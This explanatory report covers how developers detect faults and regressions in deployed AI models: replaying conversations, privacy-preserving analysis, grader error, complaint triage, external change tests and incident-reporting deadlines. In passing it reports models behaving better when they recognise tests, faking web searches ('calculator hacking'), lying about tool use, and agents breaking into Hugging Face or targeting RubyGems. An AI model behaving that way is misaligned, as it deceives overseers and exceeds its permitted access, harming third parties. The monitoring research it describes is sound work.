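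The researchers found that with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the logarithm of the highest probability of a dangerous answer shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. The method estimates this pattern by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

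Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the settings they tested, the method underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. It was also fairly accurate at forecasting power-seeking and other unwanted choices in multiple-choice questions.

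An estimate within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much more useful than a test that found nothing. The bigger weakness is that the researchers drew their test prompts and their simulated deployment from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. The researchers suggest tracking the highest probability of a dangerous answer in live traffic, which could warn a developer that a model is getting close to giving one, but they did not test this.

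### Replaying real conversations

Written test prompts rarely match what users send. Since 2025 OpenAI has experimented with replaying real conversations through a new model before release. The company takes a conversation from ChatGPT, removes identifying details, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit searches for new ones. After release, OpenAI can apply the same graders to real traffic to check the forecasts it made from the replays.

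The main study, by Williams and colleagues, used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7.

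Replay is also less artificial than traditional evaluations. In an OpenAI experiment, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

The results are less impressive when compared with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. It did better where rates had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about those cases, so replay is still useful, but its forecasts are not reliable enough to be the only basis for a release decision.

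The worst error in the replay forecasts was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it has run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 answers. The forecast from replay was that the rate would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The researchers revised their method after GPT-5.4 came out but before they looked at the results from real traffic, so the revised forecasts were blind but were not all made before release.

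The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They suspect the main problem was that the replay system generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Replay on separate software would also miss bugs in the serving infrastructure, but comparing its results with production could help to find them. If a released model fails more often in production than when it answers the same conversations on a server known to work correctly, something in production is probably wrong.

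Agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased agent actually repeat those actions could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, a model asked to tell the simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance.

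Outsiders can use a weaker version of replay. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict the rates of many ordinary chat problems within about a factor of three. Old chat logs rarely involve tools, however, and the errors were about 37 times as large for the six problems most closely tied to agents, such as lying about using tools.

No version of replay is likely to find very rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one message in 200,000.

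### Searching for unexpected faults, and what privacy costs

A developer can count only the faults that somebody has defined. To find others, it needs a way to explore users' conversations, which most users would not want its staff to read.

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early attempt to do this without human readers. One Claude model summarized each conversation while leaving out private details. Software grouped similar summaries, another model gave each group a title and description, and the system discarded groups that came from too few people. A final model removed any description that still contained private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio put 94% in the right category.

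Clio's best results concerned misbehaving users. It found a network of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It would be worse at finding a fault in Claude. If Clio sorts conversations by topic, a server bug that spoils one answer in 100 on every topic would not form its own group. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio cannot find a rare event, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

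OpenAI has tried searching more directly for the model's mistakes. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT was to blame. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. A fixed test would probably not include that request, but the user's annoyance revealed the mistake. The method is much less suited to finding flattery or shared delusions, because users often enjoy them.

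Hiding small groups of conversations protects users' privacy, but it can also hide a new fault, which affects only a few conversations at first. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it accepts less privacy by keeping the small groups and letting a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that protections that rely on language models to remove private details can also fail.

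Differential privacy instead provides a mathematical guarantee that limits how much adding or removing any one conversation can change the probability of any published result. Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a related system in which a model classifies transcripts inside secure hardware that no person can look into, and only noisy totals come out.

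Adding noise to a count to protect privacy would hardly delay an alarm for a fault that the developer has already defined. With a common privacy setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the number of failures in 10,000 answers already varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30. Privacy is a much bigger obstacle at the next step, when engineers need to read the failed answers, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

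Mistakes by the monitoring system are also harder to find when nobody can read the conversations. In the spring of 2026, three outside research groups each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch. Its own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks, which would be too slow during an incident. One group's sample covered the period just before and after a model release, which would suit a search for regressions.

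Privacy rules also leave some customers out of the sample. The Insights pilot excluded business and API customers. OpenAI's main replay study excluded them too, along with any conversation with file attachments and any user who had not let the company use their data to improve its models. A fault that affected only large companies' documents would not have appeared in either sample, even with millions of conversations.

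### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the grader in the invented service misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. The measured baseline rate of bad answers becomes 12.5% instead of 10%. A fault in 0.8% of traffic then raises the measured rate by only 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.16. The sample needed to detect it rises from 218,000 answers to about 471,000.

Larger samples can compensate for steady errors like these, but not for a change in the grader. If the developer upgrades the grading model and the new one fails 5.2% of good answers instead of 5%, the measured failure rate rises by 0.18 points, more than the fault itself would add. Staff could then spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist. To guard against this, the developer can keep a set of answers that people have already judged and test each new grader on it before trusting the chart.

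False alarms are most troublesome when the misbehaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would flag about 3,000 good answers in a sample of three million. If the misbehaviour occurs once in a million answers, about three real cases would be mixed in with those false alarms.

Graders also tend to be wrong about particular subjects. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed sexual content when the user had asked for a translation. They judged the filters against another Claude model's scores, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been that model's. Better models make better graders. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 found more real problems with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models did.

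When Sheahan and Carroll hid the model's private reasoning from their grader, the grader's errors roughly tripled in cases where the model had concealed its uncertainty. A grader may also favour models that resemble it. The researchers used an OpenAI model to compare several companies' products and acknowledged that it might be biased in this way. They repeated the comparison with a different grader and got almost the same ranking, but that grader was also an OpenAI model and could have shared the bias.

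If a measure doesn't respond to the fault at all, the divergence between healthy and faulty answers is zero, and the formula for the delay divides by zero. Lowering the threshold would only produce more false alarms. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI relied on in April 2025 were worse than such a measure, because they favoured the faulty answers.

A developer can test in advance whether a measure would detect a fault by deliberately breaking a copy of the product. The developer might delete part of each conversation, send short requests to the wrong type of server or instruct the model to agree with everything. If the measure barely changes, the developer needs a different one.

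## How to turn complaints into a confirmed fault

Complaints can point to faults that a developer never thought to measure, but many come from people whose product is working as well as it did the week before. Much of the recognition lag is spent separating the true reports from the false ones, because staff would waste weeks if they believed every complaint and leave real faults in place if they believed none.

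### Sorting the reports

A complaint is most useful if it includes a request identifier, a code that lets engineers look up which model, server and software version produced the answer. A feedback button can attach one automatically, and OpenAI rebuilt Codex's feedback command in 2025 for a similar purpose. A post on Reddit has no identifier, so staff have to ask its author for one.

Staff then compare the number of complaints with the usual level, adjusting for traffic because a popular launch brings more users and therefore more complaints. If about 200 people complain independently in an ordinary week, the total typically varies by about √200, or 14, by chance. The real variation is larger because people read each other's posts, so past weeks are a better guide than this formula.

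Grouping complaints by segment can reveal a fault that hardly affects the total. Suppose a bug sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, as happened to Claude in August 2025, and that users are ten times as likely to complain about the answers from those servers. If the developer normally gets 200 complaints a week, that share of traffic would usually produce 1.6 of them. With the bug it produces 16, and the total rises to about 214. The 14 extra complaints would be hard to notice in the total, but ten times the usual number from one small group of servers is very unlikely to be chance. Staff should count the people complaining rather than the complaints, because one customer can file a dozen.

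The next step is to look for a change that could explain the pattern. Timing alone is weak evidence at a company that deploys something every day, because every surge in complaints will follow a deployment. A change is much more likely to be the cause if it affected the same models, servers or app versions that the complaints involve.

To reproduce the fault, engineers resend the original request many times, both to the suspect server and to one they know works. If the bad answer appears 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 attempts. Failing to reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence that the user was wrong.

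Engineers can also compare the new version of the product with an old one, but only if they have a test of quality. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes releases of a coding agent that passed functional tests, which check that the software runs correctly, but made the agent less effective or less efficient. The open-source agent Qwen Code CLI had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured how well it completed representative programming tasks.

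Complaints may get harder to confirm as a product matures, because a smaller share of them are about crashes, which leave an error message. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified the problems users reported with open models. For the original Qwen model, 60% of reports were about crashes and 21% were about incorrect behaviour. The share about incorrect behaviour was 40% for the later Qwen2.5.

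### How much a surge in complaints proves

Consider an invented product that develops a new fault in one week out of 20. Complaints surge in 70% of the weeks with a new fault. They also surge in 20% of the other weeks, because of a viral post, a rival's launch or chance. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after a surge:

P(fault | surge) = (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 16%

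The surge has tripled the probability of a fault, but there is still probably nothing wrong. This estimate depends heavily on the starting figure of 5%, which is an average over all weeks. If the company has just made a large change to its servers, the chance of a new fault that week might be 20%, and the same surge would raise it to 47%.

Reports that describe the same specific symptom are much stronger evidence. Say that 2% of ordinary complaints mention the product forgetting earlier instructions, and that a memory fault would raise this to 20%. Each report of forgetting then multiplies the odds of a memory fault by 10, and each report that doesn't mention it multiplies them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. If staff already suspect a memory fault and find that three of ten reports mention forgetting, the odds increase by a factor of

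10³ × 0.82⁷ ≈ 240

That raises the probability from 16% to 98%.

This calculation assumes the reports are independent. If two of the three users were repeating the first one's post, staff really have one report of forgetting among eight, and the probability falls to 31%.

Staff can also mistake a coincidence for a fault if they choose the symptom after reading the reports. If the product could develop any of 50 equally likely faults, each with its own symptom, some symptom will occasionally appear three times by chance. The same three reports would then raise the probability of a fault only to about 48%. To test the suspicion, staff can check ten new reports for that symptom. If two of them mention it, the probability rises to about 95%.

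Staff can act before they are that sure. If undoing a change does a tenth as much harm as leaving a real fault in place for another week, a 10% chance that the change is to blame is enough to justify undoing it. The surge alone would meet that standard if only one change could have caused it. With three equally likely changes, each has about a 5% chance of being the cause, so staff need to narrow them down first. Whoever sorts the complaints therefore needs a quick way to reach someone who can undo a change, even before the evidence is complete.

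### Why people complain about an unchanged model

Complaints about a model can increase because people come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compared answers from two models and could reject both. If the share of rejections rises for the same two models, either voters have become stricter or more attentive, or the answers have got worse for another reason, such as harder questions. The researchers therefore controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and repeated the analysis on easy English ones. They also considered whether companies had changed how they served the models, which is harder for outsiders to rule out.

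People also change what they use a model for. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. The more months separated the earlier prompts from the test, the more often the model trained on them lost. A user whose requests have drifted may be getting worse results from a model that hasn't changed, so the complaint can be accurate even though engineers will find no bug.

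### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. This was possible because OpenAI still offered both versions through its API.

Some of the changes between March and June were large. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of opinion-poll questions it answered fell from 98% to 22%. But its score on questions that required several Wikipedia searches rose from 1% to 38%, mainly because the March version had often used the wrong format.

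Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. A model gains most of its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model uses for a given prompt.

The programming result supports their argument. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which prevented the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

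The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, but used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that it was equally bad at the task in both months. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and the revised study still found a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

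These findings are compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor chose composite numbers with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 did in March. GPT-4's score is therefore poor evidence that it could test for primes, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using such a rule.

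Still, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of capability. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen most of it fail in June, even though the code inside the formatting marks was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this problem. The distinction mainly helps someone sorting complaints choose a repair. If the model still has the capability, a different prompt can often fix the problem, and a developer can test this within hours.

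Willison (2023) thought people were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, and complained that OpenAI published no release notes. But he described the Claude Code complaints of 2026 as "grounded in real problems". Past complaints that proved false are a reason to start with a low probability that a new one is right, but not to ignore new evidence.

### Testing a model from outside

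Outsiders usually can't compare an old version with a new one, because the company has already removed the old one. They have to save answers in advance and test whether later answers differ by more than chance would explain. *ChatLog* (2023) did this early on, recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and, for some of them, every day.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a more general test that doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. An auditor collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service in question. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The auditor then calculates

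distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the same model produced both sets, the distance should be close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to find out how large it could be by chance. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision.

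Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 services that nine companies offered for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang had co-founded one of the companies, Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says the researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

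A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to detect this way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance. The test would probably have missed Claude's misrouting in its worst hour, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, unless the misrouted answers were much more distinctive than the compressed model's. Cai and colleagues also warned that ordinary differences between companies' software can make a service fail the test even when it runs the original model.

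*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can detect very small changes at a fraction of the cost of earlier methods. It sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. It often detected a single additional training step.

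Many services do not reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same word.

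The method runs each of five such prompts three times. An unchanged model that is equally likely to answer with either of two words would still give the same word all three times on a quarter of the prompts, but it would do so on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

The table shows what a year of hourly checks would cost with each method at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last column gives the probability that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures come from two studies that used different sets of models, so small differences between the figures mean little.

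| Test | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model Equality Testing | $146 | 0.67 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | $67 | 0.88 |
| Tied first words | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

Both of the cheaper methods found changes in real services. The log-probability study checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. When the researchers contacted several of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The study of tied words followed 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

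These tests detect changes, which aren't necessarily faults. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have been a superficial adjustment to how the service displayed tokens. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, returned log probabilities, and Anthropic offered none as of March 2025. A test of one token would also miss faults that appear only in long conversations and faults in the product code around a model. A developer could still use either method to decide when to run a more expensive evaluation.

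### Complaints about somebody else's model

Some people who complain about a model are using an unofficial reseller instead of the developer's own service. These resellers, called "shadow APIs", claim to provide well-known models, often at lower prices or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They checked 24 models from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a test designed to identify the model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

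Customers can cheaply check whether they are getting the model they were promised. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the fact that models pick some answers more often than others when asked for a random number, letter or colour. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those of the official model. It reached the right conclusion more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs the paper examined.

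But a reseller can fail this test while serving the right model, for instance by adding a hidden system prompt. A dishonest reseller could also pass the test by recognising its questions and sending only those to the real model. A simpler check is for the developer to search its own records for the request identifier that a user supplies. If the identifier isn't there, the answer probably came from somewhere else.

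### Public trackers of coding agents

MarginLab started testing Claude Code in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. MarginLab gives the latest public version 50 programming tasks a day and records how many it completes. Because the tests run the product itself, they could detect faults in the product code as well as in the model.

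The tracker's main weakness is its small sample. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the pass rate has to move by 13.8 percentage points in a day to count as statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points over a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks. The word-limit instruction of April 2026 reduced Claude's score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3% and lasted four days, so the tracker would probably have missed it. At the 5% significance level, an unchanged agent would also cross the daily threshold about 18 times a year, and about half of those crossings would look like declines.

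A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark family the tasks come from, suggested on Hacker News that the tracker run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's developer had estimated there that the existing test, which a $200 monthly subscription covered, would cost $100–150 a day at API prices. By that estimate, the larger test would cost $3,000–9,000 a day. DailyBench, an earlier project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

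In January 2026, this tracker came closest to detecting a fault early. A user opened the Hacker News thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* by posting that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month. A member of the Claude Code team thanked people for reporting it and said Anthropic had introduced a fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January.

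The tracker may not have detected this fault, because the dates don't fit well. If the drop was four percentage points, a fault that lasted two or three days would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by 40 to 60 points to cause it. Most of the decline must have had another cause or been chance. Anthropic had already fixed the fault by the time it replied, and it has not said whether it found the fault through the tracker, users' complaints or its own staff.

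There seems to be no well-documented case in which a public tracker identified a fault before the developer did. Outsiders have identified faults first by other means, as johnzfitch did with the start-up fault in Codex.

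## Reporting deadlines and when their clocks start

The European Union and California require AI developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days and generally run from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that takes six months to notice a fault can therefore still report it on time. These laws also cover only severe harm, so a developer would not have to report most quality regressions.

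### What each law covers

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

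A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction. A quality regression would therefore be reportable only if it led to one of the harms in the definition, as it could if a faulty update made hiring software exclude applicants because of their ethnicity.

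Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but for now it has little to apply to. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that in July the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that none of its systems count as high-risk yet.

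Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, but the models behind the leading ones fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It requires their providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*), but it doesn't set a number of days. Providers report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission that has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

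The deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories promise to report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the 15 days start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

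A company may know about an incident before it knows that its model was involved. OpenAI had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face by 17 July 2026 but did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It would have had at least three more days to report if the clock started when it learned of its agents' involvement rather than when it learned of the attack.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a "catastrophic risk" and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The fourth category, which requires no injury,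 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Developers must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly described the limit as 15 days from the incident. That rule would have been much stricter, because a developer that took 16 days to notice an incident would already have missed the deadline.

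New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, closely follows California's law. The main difference is its 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote before the final amendments that the 72 hours start once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have started the clock once a developer knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

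| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Longest deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Applies, but the main high-risk rules do not yet | 15 days from awareness | 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure or widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Without undue delay" | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure |
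| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not covered here |

### One fault under each clock

Suppose that on day 0 an update causes a general-purpose chatbot to give wrong advice about medicines, and several users end up in hospital. On day 20, staff reading complaints suspect that something is wrong. On day 30, they confirm that the update caused the wrong advice and that the advice led to the hospital stays.

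| Rule | Latest report if suspicion starts the clock | Latest report if confirmation starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Day 35 | Day 45 |
| Article 73, if this were a high-risk system | Day 35 | Day 45 |
| California, if the law covered the harm | Day 35 | Day 45 |
| New York from 2027, if the law covered the harm | Day 23 | Day 33 |

Several of these dates are hypothetical. Neither state law would cover the fault, because it caused only a few hospital stays, far short of 50 deaths, and nobody lost control of the model. Article 73 would not cover it either, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. That leaves Article 55, which sets no fixed number of days for reporting, and the Code if the developer has signed it.

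Even where Article 73 does apply, the 15 days are only an outer limit. If the evidence on day 20 already made it reasonably likely that the system had caused the harm, the provider would have to report immediately and could not wait until day 35.

A customer's report could also make the deadline earlier. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a business that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. If a customer had identified the incident on day 10, the provider would have known by day 11, and its 15 days to report would have run out by day 26, before its own staff had confirmed anything.

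If the update had only made the chatbot worse at programming, no rule in the table would require a report, however many people it affected. The same would apply to the bug that misrouted Claude's requests in 2025 and to GPT-4's laziness. Grok's sexualised images are harder to classify, because they may have infringed fundamental rights on a large scale. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. But the ban does not itself require a developer to report when its product starts producing such images.

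Shorter deadlines can remove only part of the delay. Replacing a 15-day limit with New York's 72 hours would move the last day for reporting from day 45 to day 33. Keeping the 15-day limit but confirming the fault 15 days sooner would move it to day 30, and users would also stop receiving the bad advice about two weeks earlier.

Reporting rules also affect how a provider repairs a high-risk system. Article 73 requires corrective action without delay, but the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified logs as things to consider. A provider that rolls back a faulty update should therefore keep the faulty version and its logs.

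### Whether these clocks reward not looking

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't limit how long the company can take to notice it. Anthropic's earliest known break-in during a hacking test happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. If the Code's five-day limit applied, a report made within five days of that discovery would have been on time, about seven months after the event.

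The worry is that a duty to report makes monitoring less attractive. Consider a developer deciding whether to pay for a new monitor that would catch reportable faults. Its expected costs are

with the monitor: M + f × R

without it: f × q × L

where M is the price of the monitor, f is the chance of a reportable fault, R is the cost of reporting one, q is the chance that outsiders expose a fault the developer missed, and L is what that exposure would cost.

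Suppose the monitor costs $100,000 a year, the chance of a fault is 10%, and outsiders would expose 20% of missed faults at a cost of $10 million each. If the developer has no duty to report, the cost of a report, R, is zero. The monitor is then worth buying, because it avoids an expected loss of $200,000. Now suppose a new law requires reports, and each one costs the developer $2 million in legal work, scrutiny and lost business. The expected cost with the monitor rises to $300,000, so the developer would save $100,000 by not monitoring.

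These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out a major reason developers monitor their products, which is that customers leave if the answers get worse. A monitor meant to protect quality will also catch some dangerous faults. Anthropic searched its old transcripts for break-ins in 2026 although no deadline required it to, which is some evidence against the idea that developers prefer ignorance. The argument that they do is stronger for searches with little commercial value, such as rereading the records of old tests.

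A reporting clock that starts at "determination" gives a company a reason to put off deciding what its monitors found, since it can delay the report that way without switching them off. This lengthens the recognition lag between suspicion and confirmation.

A case from September 2026 shows how much can depend on whether a developer confirms an incident. Outside security researchers reported that in May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as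 a message board.

OpenAI may have investigated properly and found no attack, so this doesn't show that it avoided finding out. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be. But OpenAI, which would have to file any report, also decided whether there was anything to report.

One remedy is constructive knowledge, a legal rule that treats a company as knowing whatever it would have found with reasonable care. US medical privacy rules already treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a careful developer would have found the chatbot fault on day 8, a 15-day limit would expire on day 23, a week before staff confirmed the fault.

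This rule would be hard to apply to subtle faults, because there is no agreed standard for how quickly a careful developer should find one. Detection time depends heavily on how the developer divides its traffic into segments, and a court would have to decide which division was reasonable. The rule would work better where a warning already existed, such as an alert that staff dismissed or unread complaints.

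Legislators have also required some monitoring directly. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents and to assess risks from the use of their models. The Code adds monitoring after release and a search for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and social media. In California, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. These requirements are general, and none sets a sample size or a maximum time for finding a fault of a given size. A regulator could ask for more concrete evidence, such as the results of tests in which a developer deliberately breaks a copy of its product and measures how long its monitors take to detect the fault.

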